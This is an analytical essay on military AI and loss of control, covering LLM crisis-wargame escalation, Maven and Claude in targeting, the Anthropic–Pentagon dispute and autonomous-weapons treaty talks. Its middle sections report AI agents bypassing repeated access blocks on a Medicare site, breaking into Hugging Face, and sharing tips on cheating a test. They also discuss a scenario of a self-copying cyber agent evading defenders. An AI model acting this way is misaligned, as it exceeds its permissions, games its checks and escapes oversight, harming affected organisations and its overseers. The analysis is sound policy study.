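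GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference cannot come entirely from the choice of models. Part of it comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two sides choosing on each turn. If each choice carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The remaining difference probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models had a position to lose and an opponent that kept threatening them, while Jensen's only answered one question.

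In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested which parts of a simulated crisis's set-up lead AI players to escalate. They gave the players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let them describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after the analysts gave Red additional tactical nuclear weapons. They began to use nuclear weapons when the analysts then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

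There are now at least three explanations of why models escalate. Payne suggests that their training may make concessions harder for them than escalation. Panda and Reddie blame the books and articles models learn from, which contain a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about how to accept defeat. League and Dawson suspect the goals the game sets. Their evidence is thin, since they ran each version only a few times and changed two things about Payne's setup at once, leaving the goals open and not offering a menu of actions. They estimate that a few hundred runs with one model would be enough to separate these effects. Until someone does those runs, it seems premature to speak of a general bias towards escalation in language models.

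Small changes to a prompt make a large difference to what models choose. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises a country that has nuclear weapons against one that has none, and chooses only the last move after nine rounds of rising tension. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when the same prompt was in Japanese rather than English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), based on a crisis over Greenland, found that framing the situation in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation, though it counted hostile rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation too. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. When only the order of the options changed, a model gave the same answer all five times to just 43% of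 the questions about escalation.

### What simulated leaders can show

None of this is good evidence about how presidents would behave. Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data about language models, and that studying human behaviour requires human players. A model has no family who could die in the nuclear war it threatens. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* makes a similar criticism of abstract games between models and recommends detailed scenarios built on doctrine, historical cases and exercises with human players. Games with human players have a related weakness, because the players know that nobody will die and usually want something to happen.

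The experiments are more informative about AI systems as advisers. If a general asks for the best course of action in a crisis, the same model may recommend a nuclear threat on one attempt and diplomacy on the next. In Jensen and colleagues' study, repeated answers to about a quarter of the escalation questions included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option. This inconsistency is a strong reason not to act on a single answer. But it is not evidence that a model would start a war, because the study did not include the people who would read the advice, or the documents and instructions that a military version would have.

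League and Dawson noticed another limit in a series of Napoleonic games. France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history in this way may seem bold in one scenario and cautious in another without having assessed either. Its advice would be least reliable in a new kind of crisis, when leaders might want advice most.

These studies hardly test the effect of speed. Payne's models exchanged moves in turns, Jensen's answered questions separately, and Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour. Only RAND's game involved systems whose speed was part of the result. A better test would put human commanders in charge of fast autonomous forces on both sides, randomly vary whether the forces could reply without permission, and measure how often the commanders asked for larger weapons or gave up authority over them. Without such a test, the claim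 that fast fighting pushes people out of strategic decisions is plausible but has very little evidence behind it.

### A war in which every machine obeyed

Suppose the theory is right and the fight in the strait ends in nuclear war. That would be a catastrophe, but it might not mean that anyone had lost control of AI.

Every drone followed its instructions, and either navy's drones would have retreated if their admiral had ordered it. Neither admiral could command the enemy's drones, so for a few minutes nobody could direct the fight as a whole. But nobody controls the whole of any battle, including those between armies with swords, so this doesn't mean the drones were outside anyone's control.

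The remedies also differ. The drones already obeyed orders, but the admirals were afraid to call them back, so more obedient drones would not have prevented the war. Greater distance between the fleets, a limit on automatic replies, or a ceasefire signal agreed on beforehand by both sides might have prevented it. None of these measures would help with an AI agent that evades its developers.

Machine-speed fighting could still lead to passive loss of control, in which people delegate under pressure. After several such clashes, both navies might leave their drones on automatic permanently. Control would then be hard to regain, because the officers who knew how to fight without the drones would retire, and the first government to restore human approval would be vulnerable while it retrained its crews. But this dependence would take years to develop, and a single flash war could destroy a country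 long before then.

Red in the Livermore game does not fit neatly on either side. It was told to settle a border dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used in the attempt. A real government that gave this instruction would probably not mean "whatever the consequences". A model that pursued the goal even if it meant nuclear war would be following the words of the instruction while ignoring most of what the government cared about, which is close to what safety researchers mean by misalignment. An AI system that plans a campaign can fail in this way without ever disobeying an order, whereas a drone programmed to return fire cannot, because it does not choose a strategy.

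## Do AI agents bring loss of control into armed forces?

A homing drone cannot plan a campaign, so the continuum argument depends on some other system that could extend AI's role from targeting to strategy. General-purpose models could do this. Armed forces now use models from the same companies whose agents, in 2026, broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. Catastrophic-risk advocates therefore no longer have to argue by analogy with drones, because military headquarters now use the same kind of AI that was involved in the incidents they fear.

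### From drone footage to language models

The best-documented military use of these models is in the Maven Smart System, an American decision-support system built by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces the system to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and software could do basic tasks such as counting vehicles. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over.

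Maven now puts many sources of intelligence on one map, and US Central Command's version drew on 179 in 2024. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A user can select a box, compare the weapons that could reach the target, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The system helped American forces strike over 1,000 targets in the first day of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven, up from about 20,000 in May 2025 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

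Palantir later added language models, which let an analyst question the data in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and ask for possible courses of action. Palantir also provides a tool for building AI assistants inside Maven. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Claude was the model used for this work until the Pentagon fell out with its maker, Anthropic.

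Maven is the best evidence so far that simple targeting software can prepare the way for more general AI. It already had data links and trained users when language models arrived, which must have made the models easier to adopt and more useful, as Volokh's account of slippery slopes would predict. However, Maven is a decision-support system that advises people, so this path from simple to general AI did not need autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has also put Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT on a portal for general staff work, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. That did not require automating targeting first, and commercial progress would probably have brought language models into headquarters anyway.

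### What the models may decide

Accounts of Claude's part in the Iran war differ. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used it for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on that connected Maven's other parts and made them easier to operate, but did not recommend targets directly. Both accounts could be true, because an officer who asks Claude to list what the other software has found is using it to identify targets, even if Claude found none of them. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the details are not public, as The Soufan Center (2026) noted in March.

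Formally, the models have no authority to attack. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, according to Defense One, and a strike normally passes through intelligence staff, a weapons specialist, a lawyer and planners. There is no public report of a language model ordering a strike.

But software does a growing share of the work that comes before a person's approval. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, lists reported uses of AI in Iran that include ranking targets by importance and assessing whether attacking them would be legal. A person who approves a target that software has found, ranked and marked as lawful may have little to add. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, though the work was less rushed than that suggests, because many teams worked at once and planners had presumably prepared many of the targets before the war. The faster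 targets arrive, the more tempting it is to trust the software's summary.

American plans go further than present practice. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which his government calls the Department of War (2026). One of its projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it). The strategy calls for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and gives a monthly board the power to waive requirements not in statute. It also states that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" could just mean coordination between offices here, but if it means what safety researchers mean by it, Hegseth has acknowledged the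 danger they worry about and decided to accept it.

This strategy is close to premise 4 of the continuum argument, in which armed forces give AI agents larger tasks. It also cites competition as the reason, as Hendrycks and his co-authors would expect. But a strategy doesn't show what has been deployed. In September an American official told Vincent, for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), that he could not build agents on the Pentagon's general portal, and that he did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government computers. A photograph with the same article shows a military team teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents, so access seems to be uneven. The military's use of agents may also become harder to follow from outside. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, and in Vincent's *Questions about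 DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) experts urged it to publish more, as it had under its old name.

### Agents outside their limits

OpenAI has disclosed two important cases of its agents acting outside their limits in 2026. In one, the July escape, agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face. Gordon, citing two OpenAI researchers, reports that the agents had earlier set up a message board to share tips on cheating in the test. She also reports that Anthropic's Claude got into the systems of at least three other organisations during a similar experiment, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI.

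The second case happened earlier but came to light later. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines tried to use an Australian government website of Medicare statistics. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly bypassed repeated blocks, read files that were not public and wrote others to an internal server. Officials were not aware of it accessing any personal Medicare information.

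OpenAI found the breach about two months later, in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which compiles press reports and OpenAI's own account, says the agent had reached four Australian government systems. OpenAI sent its notice on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency that ran the website told Australia's cybersecurity authorities five days later. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, calling the situation "obviously unacceptable". OpenAI has said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

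The Medicare case did less damage than the Hugging Face one but is probably more revealing. A hacking test rewards an agent for breaking into things, so an agent that breaks into the wrong thing has taken too far a behavior its developers chose to encourage. Research into medicine spending requires no hacking, but the agent seems to have treated a refusal of access as just another obstacle to getting the data.

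Neither case fully meets the definition of loss of control. For a while the agents acted outside anyone's control, but nothing in the reports suggests that people struggled to regain it once they knew what was happening. The cases are good evidence for premise 5, that AI agents sometimes pursue goals in ways their operators neither intended nor foresaw, but much weaker evidence that agents will resist being stopped.

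These cases are also a poor guide to how often agents go wrong. OpenAI runs its agents an enormous number of times, and the public hears about a handful of runs that went wrong. But the company found the Medicare breach only because another incident prompted it to look, so there may be others that nobody has found.

### What carries over to a military network

Suppose a planning staff asks an agent to estimate how much fuel an enemy has near the front. The staff's own intelligence is incomplete, so the agent tries an ally's logistics network, which it is permitted to connect to but which refuses it access. If it behaves like the agent in the Medicare case, it will look for a way around the refusal, and the staff may receive a good answer without learning how the agent got it.

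The agents' habit of working around obstacles does not depend on anything specific to medicine statistics, so it could easily carry over to armed forces. Slow detection could carry over too. OpenAI employs people who understand these agents better than almost any officer does, and they missed the breach for two months.

The consequences could be worse with a military agent. Australia and OpenAI could settle what had happened by email, even if they did it badly. If an American military agent entered a Chinese government network, Beijing would see an intrusion by the American armed forces and might not believe that the agent had acted alone. An AI agent could cause an international crisis more directly this way than by recommending a nuclear threat, as language models have done in simulated crises, because the crisis would not depend on anyone taking its advice.

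OpenAI's test differs from military use in several ways. Military commands keep their secret work on separate, classified networks, and an agent there may have no way to reach outside systems. OpenAI also thought its test environment was sealed, but a network with several physical barriers should be harder to leave. Maven's assistants also work through permissions that administrators can withdraw. And a company testing how well a model can hack has a reason to let it try, while a military planning staff does not.

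Military use may also make faulty agents harder to correct. In peacetime, a developer can stop its agents for a week while it investigates. A headquarters that found a fault on the second day of a war would have to choose between using an agent that sometimes exceeds its permissions and doing without it while the enemy kept using its own agents. The January strategy suggests that the Pentagon would keep using the agent. An armed force could prepare for this by practising without its agents, as ships' crews practise navigating without satellites.

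### A cyber weapon that copies itself

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, by Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University, describes a much worse case, in which these agents plan and carry out cyber operations with no human involvement. When the paper appeared in 2025, its authors knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such agents.

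Dubber and Lazar think the two groups best placed to see the danger have both missed it. They argue that safety researchers describe loss of control vaguely and usually assume superintelligence. Specialists in military ethics have concentrated on physical weapons, which need fuel, ammunition and maintenance. Those needs limit the damage that a drone could do if it escaped its owners, so the paper compares a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. Software, by contrast, needs no fuel of its own and can copy itself.

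In their scenario, a government builds a cyber agent so that it can threaten a rival's electricity, fuel and water. Because it is afraid of falling behind, it deploys the agent before testing it properly. The agent gets loose, either from the laboratory or after deployment, and spreads copies or parts of itself across many networks. Defenders who remove some of them cannot be sure they have removed them all. The agent remains on the internet for a long time, mostly quiet, and occasionally attacks something people depend on.

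The first part of this has become more plausible since they wrote. Dubber and Lazar found that AI tools could already help with every stage of a cyberattack, but were weakest at the last, in which an agent decides alone what to do inside a messy real network. They expected combining the tools to be much easier than building superintelligence. In 2026 agents got into the systems of a real company and a real government without a person directing each step, so skeptics can no longer rely on the claim that agents succeed only in artificial puzzles.

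The motive is partly convincing. Governments already use cyber operations to threaten one another's infrastructure. Dubber and Lazar add that a small country might want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate if an attack destroyed its government or cut it off. But a deterrent works only if the enemy believes in it. Elsewhere they explain that cyber weapons are hard to verify because revealing a weakness lets the other side repair it. The owner of a dead hand would face the same problem, because it could claim to have one but could hardly prove that it worked. The Soviet Union also kept people involved in Perimeter, its nuclear dead hand, although its leaders feared a first strike more than most governments fear a cyberattack.

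Replication is the least certain step. Neither of OpenAI's agents reportedly copied itself to another organisation's computers and carried on working there. Capable models are large and need powerful processors. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of well-resourced companies without anyone noticing in time, and that an agent could put its main parts only on machines with capacity to spare. But a large file only has to be moved once, whereas a large model uses processors and electricity for as long as it runs, and the owners of expensive processors tend to notice when somebody else is using them. A smaller model would be easier to hide but probably worse at evading skilled defenders. Dubber and Lazar grant that delays and limited bandwidth would slow a model spread over many machines, but they treat these as engineering problems that well-funded states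 might solve within a few years. That seems plausible but uncertain.

Another objection is that an autonomous agent would be too fragile to survive without help. The paper answers that computer networks are easier to interpret than battlefields, because each packet of data carries a label in a standard format. It cites WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 worms that spread around the world and did more than $14 billion of damage, although neither could adapt. This is a good answer to doubts about whether an agent could spread, and it also shows that a cyber weapon can get out of control without AI.

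The scenario is a credible route to a lasting loss of control but a less certain route to mass death. The paper places the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, which killed more than 200,000 people, near the bottom of its catastrophic range. The worms did far less harm. A long failure of electricity and water across a whole region might do as much, but Dubber and Lazar do not estimate how long it would last or how many people it would kill.

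They want operators of power and water systems to divide their networks into separate parts, keep manual controls that work without a network, and store critical records where no hacker can reach them. These measures would be worth having even for a utility that doubts the scenario, because they protect against criminals and foreign governments as well as rogue agents.

Dubber and Lazar's paper is awkward for the continuum argument. It supports the fear that military AI could escape control, but it also gives a reason to think that the danger is unlikely to come from the physical weapons humanitarian campaigners oppose. Someone persuaded by the paper would worry more about cyber commands than about drone factories, because a government could build the kind of agent the paper describes without owning any autonomous drones.

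### The case that inaccuracy is the danger

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the AI industry, thinks that focusing narrowly on human oversight and companies' "red lines" misses the main fault of these models in war, which is that they fabricate information. She argues that fabrication is inherent in a system that produces probable outputs, and that such models are unlikely to cope with situations unlike their training data, which arise constantly in war. Using them for targeting could then lead to indiscriminate killing even if every model remained under its operators' control.

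She also thinks the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is superficial in practice, because people tend to defer to what a machine recommends. She therefore argues that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable to run an autonomous weapon, they must also be too unreliable to advise the person who fires a weapon.

That does not always follow. A doctor may reasonably use a screening test that is often wrong if a better test follows before anyone operates. Unreliable advice is likewise tolerable if the person who receives it can check it and does. But Khlaaf is right wherever the check has become a formality, as it apparently had for the Israeli officers who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. Her argument depends on how good the human check is, which differs from one headquarters to another.

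Her evidence about the models is weaker. She writes that they often fabricate at "a rate of 50% accuracy" but gives no source, and the figure means little without a specified task. A model may be nearly perfect at summarising a weather report and useless at guessing a general's intentions. Her claim that models cannot handle new problems is also hard to reconcile with the incidents of 2026, since an agent that finds an unforeseen way into a company's systems has solved a new problem. However, code gives clear signs of success and failure, while a battlefield often gives none until someone has died, so skill at coding need not carry over to combat.

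The hardest real case for everyone is the American missile strike on a girls' school in Minab on 28 February, which killed about 175 people, most of them pupils. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and had been fenced off from it between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently never updated its records, and the school became a target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven in this campaign to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons.

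The fatal mistake in Minab was an old entry in a database that people maintained. No agent escaped human control, and nobody has shown that a language model made anything up. The case supports Khlaaf's broader point that deaths are most likely to come from errors, but not her account of where the errors originate. Defense One blames speed, arguing that Maven let officers move from a list of targets to a strike faster than anyone could check the list. That is plausible, but the agency had missed a fence for about ten years, so slowing down would not have been enough. To protect the school, somebody had to be responsible for comparing the database entry with a recent photograph before the attack.

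The AI Now Institute proposes a remedy modelled on the certification of aircraft and nuclear plants. A developer would have to state exactly what a system is for and how often it may fail, and independent assessors would test it against that claim. The institute thinks the lack of such evidence justifies a moratorium on military uses of AI. Defenders of military autonomy can reply that people also make deadly errors, and that a fair test would compare the system with the staff it replaces. In the case of Minab, the staff would do poorly in that comparison.

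Accuracy tests would still miss part of the danger from agents. The agent in the Medicare case may have returned correct figures on medicine spending, so an assessor who checked only its answers could have given it full marks without learning that it had broken into a government server. Armed forces need to know what an agent did to get its answer as well as whether the answer is right.

### Who controls a model in a war?

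Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on the use of Claude. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 required contracts to allow "any lawful use". According to the court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

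On the 27th, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. A few hours later, Central Command used it in the first strikes on Iran. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. The Soufan Center observed that the government had previously applied the label only to foreign companies.

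Anthropic sued in two courts under two different laws, with different results. In California, a federal judge found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's supporting record "slim". In Washington, the appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was the defence secretary's job.

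On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even if they have shown no hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse wrote on 20 November that he thought a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

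The parties to this dispute disagreed about which people should have control, and none of them had lost it to a machine. The maker's training largely determines what the model will refuse to do, and the maker can change the model in the next version. The state chooses the supplier and writes the contract. The operator decides what to ask and whether to act on the answer. Each can have control in one sense and lack it in another. The humanitarian campaigners' standard mostly concerns the operator, who has to understand an attack and answer for it, whereas much of AI safety concerns the maker.

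The Pentagon has a serious argument that an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights. Few people would want an arms manufacturer to decide during a war which targets its missiles may hit, even if they liked its ethics. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, has also said that depending on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any one company might fall behind.

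Anthropic's position has merit too. A maker knows its product's faults better than its customers do and may reasonably refuse to sell it for uses where it isn't safe. American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so a contract that allows any lawful use leaves the limits on them mostly to Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. Khlaaf finds neither side reassuring. She calls Anthropic's stance "safety theater" and says the company has made proposals for autonomous drone swarms.

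Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes two judges at the May hearing, Gregory Katsas worrying that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". Safety researchers would agree with both. But both descriptions apply equally to the models that replaced Claude, so they cannot explain why the Pentagon should exclude Claude and welcome the others. Claude differed in that the government did not trust its maker. If unpredictability is a security risk, it is a reason to limit what any such model may do, which is roughly what Anthropic had asked for with weapons.

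A commander might prefer a model that refuses no lawful order, and such a model would be easier to control in that one respect. But it would give no more protection against the failure in the Medicare case, where the agent was pursuing the task it had been given. A contract that settles what the government may ask a model to do can't also settle what the model does while carrying out the task.

The change of supplier also tested premise 6, that a state which depends on AI agents cannot easily take its decisions back. By 10 September, Michael said, about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude, and the work on Maven had moved months earlier. So the Pentagon could remove a model from its systems during a year of war, and faster than many people would have guessed. But it replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Grok rather than going back to working without language models, and Michael said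 that Maven's users liked the new models better. Returning to the older way of targeting would be much harder. In the exercises, 20 people using Maven did what once took more than 2,000, so an army that wanted to manage without it would first have to find and train about 2,000 more people.

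## Would a treaty on autonomous weapons help to prevent loss of control?

The precedent claim is that rules for autonomous weapons would help governments make rules for advanced AI. This is true only if the two sets of rules have enough in common for the lessons to carry over. The weapons talks of 2026 provide some evidence on this, because they show what rival armed forces will accept.

### The case for a dry run

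In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre calls the governance of autonomous weapons a dry run for governing AGI. He thinks controlling AGI will require rival governments and their armed forces to cooperate, and that such cooperation is very unlikely to appear suddenly when it is needed. A weapons treaty would give officials earlier experience of working together. It would also draw a first globally agreed line between decisions that people may delegate to machines and those they may not.

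His best point is that the institutions that make rules for AI get no practice with questions of national power, which would dominate the most dangerous kind of race to AGI. Negotiating with companies about chatbots doesn't teach a regulator how to persuade a general to reveal what his software can do. The OECD, the European Union and the bodies that write technical standards tend to leave out military uses because agreement is easier without them. The rules still had this gap in 2026. During the September talks, campaigners held an event on the security exceptions in the European and South Korean AI laws, according to a meeting page from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

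Aguirre also expected a treaty on autonomous weapons to be the easiest agreement that military powers could reach on AI. In a survey that Stop Killer Robots commissioned, 61% of people opposed these weapons and 22% supported them. When AI researchers voted on the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for their field, the principle against an arms race in these weapons got more support than any other. Few companies were yet making money from weapons that a treaty might ban.

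This part of the case is weaker now than when it was made. The same critic who doubted Aguirre's shipping container of killer drones replied that such agreements look easy only until the weapons prove useful in battle. Since then, Russia and Ukraine have both used drones that find their own way to a target, and the Pentagon has announced a command for autonomous warfare. Under a treaty in 2028, armed forces would have to give up weapons they are buying, whereas in 2020 they had hardly any to give up.

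### Landmines or germs

The critic had two further objections. One was that a ban is the wrong thing to practise. In his view, AGI will arrive and will have to make life-and-death decisions, so people need experience of building autonomous systems safely. Armed forces would gain some of that experience by developing autonomous weapons under strict standards of testing and reliability, and a complete ban would prevent this.

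Aguirre answered that hardly anyone wants to ban every autonomous weapon. Engineers could still practise on missile defences and non-lethal systems, and governments would practise deciding together what to delegate. This is reasonable, but the disagreement depends on what each side wants to happen to AGI. Someone who wants companies to build it carefully will find a ban poor preparation, while for the Future of Life Institute, which opposes the race to superintelligence, a ban is close to the right model.

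The other objection was about landmines. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 already prohibits a crude autonomous weapon, the anti-personnel mine, which explodes under whoever steps on it. The critic asked whether anyone had learned much from that treaty that would help with AGI, and answered himself, "I don't know. Maybe." He later called it a rich subject for study, so his objection was more of a challenge than a refutation.

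Aguirre replied that the Biological Weapons Convention is a better comparison, and that governments have learned something from it about controlling dangerous technology. He did not explain what, but the comparison has a lot in its favour. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons and defines them largely by purpose, so a laboratory may keep a deadly germ to make a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. AI models raise the same difficulty because one model can help both a hospital and an attacker. The Ottawa Treaty did not have to deal with this problem because landmines have no peaceful use.

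The convention has a less encouraging history. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its founding members, secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades. Governments are still trying to fix this weakness. CBW Events, which follows the convention's meetings, reports that the vast majority of delegations in a working group broadly supported the direction of the group's draft report, while Iran and Russia objected.

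So governments have already learned from the convention that a ban on developing a technology with peaceful uses is unreliable if nobody can check compliance. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be useful as a rehearsal only if governments learned something from it that they could not learn from the treaties on biological weapons and landmines, most obviously how to check software.

The Ottawa Treaty on landmines shows that even a popular and well-established ban can lose members once they think they need the weapon. Most countries joined the treaty, though the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines again.

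### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 1995, they banned blinding lasers before any army had widely adopted them.

Pressure for a similar decision grew in 2026. On 25 August the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly renewed an appeal their organisations had first made in 2023. *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (Keaten, 2026) reports that they asked for bans on some autonomous weapons and restrictions on others. They warned that letting machines target people was a "moral red line" that the world was "dangerously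 close to crossing". Their organisations had not confirmed that anyone had used such weapons in battle, a more cautious position than that of the Ukrainian investigators who had examined the drones from Zaporizhzhia.

In early September, a group of government experts finished three years of work on possible rules. All members of the convention, including the United States, Russia and China, let the group adopt a description of lethal autonomous weapons and a statement that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, called this "a monumental result" when he presented the report, according to the UN's automatic transcript of *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

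Some governments immediately said they had conceded little. In the same transcript, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Another United Nations transcript records Türkiye's view that the references to human control and judgement create no new legal standard. If that reading prevails, the agreed wording places no new limits on rival armed forces.

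The passages the experts removed matter even more for the precedent claim. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported passages. The final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Campaigners wanted these words to protect civilians, but AI safety researchers use most of them too, because they need to know in advance what a system will do and to understand afterwards why it did it. These passages would probably have been the most useful part of the text in later talks on AI.

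The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the week.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. It began as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which mark words still in dispute. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text would have had delegates negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions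 had been removed.

Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and many of these exchanges took place behind closed doors. However, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

On 21 November, members agreed to spend two years drawing up an instrument by consensus. They did not decide whether it will be legally binding or whether it will prohibit any weapon. Thöni expects negotiators to work out which weapons states can already forbid under the laws of war and which they can only regulate. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the agreement as a significant step towards regulating the use of the weapons (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute,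 was much harsher, saying that states had agreed merely to talk "for the 14th year" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

Both descriptions are accurate. The talks have not collapsed, and a binding protocol remains possible, but the easy win that Aguirre predicted had not happened six years later.

### Would the rules reach a planning agent?

A weapons treaty could still help with AI agents if its definitions covered some of them. The most detailed public wording is in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025 that the experts changed before adopting their report. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a working combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the target's parameters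 in advance. The Zaporizhzhia drone would therefore count, even though engineers had chosen propane tanks as its type of target.

Suppose an AI agent studies satellite images, ranks forty enemy fuel depots and sends the list to an officer. The draft does not cover the agent, because it has no weapon and a person orders the attack. If the agent instead sends the coordinates straight to a group of armed drones, which take off and strike, the agent and drones together seem to fit the definition well.

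The difficult case lies between these two. If the officer approves all forty attacks with one click, a person has arguably intervened, and the draft's description does not specify how much intervention is enough. An army that wanted to stay outside the rules could have an officer click to approve attacks without considering them. The Israeli officers who used Lavender apparently came close to that, and a definition of this kind would not have covered their system. This gap is serious for humanitarian campaigners. It is worse for catastrophic-risk advocates, because the decisions they most want people to keep, such as whether to widen a war, involve no single target.

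A model in training is further outside the draft's scope, because it has no weapon attached and the company training it may not know that an army will ever use it. Under the draft, states would have to carry out a legal review when they study, develop or buy an autonomous weapon, so a state that built such a model into a drone would have to ask whether using the drone could break international law. But the review would not have to cover whether the model had tried to deceive its developers during testing. It would also come after training, which would be too late if the danger lay in an agent escaping from the laboratory.

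The agent that Dubber and Lazar fear, which launches cyberattacks on power stations and copies itself, would probably fall outside the definition too. The convention covers conventional weapons, and its members would have to stretch that term a long way to include software with no physical weapon attached.

A few recommendations in the draft are more promising. One is that states should ensure a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a person's involvement, including by learning during operation. Another is that people should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or that it should be able to destroy or disable itself. A third would limit how long a weapon operates, how far it ranges and how many attacks it makes. These would also be sensible rules for a company running an AI agent on the open internet, and they are probably the best evidence in the talks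 for the precedent claim.

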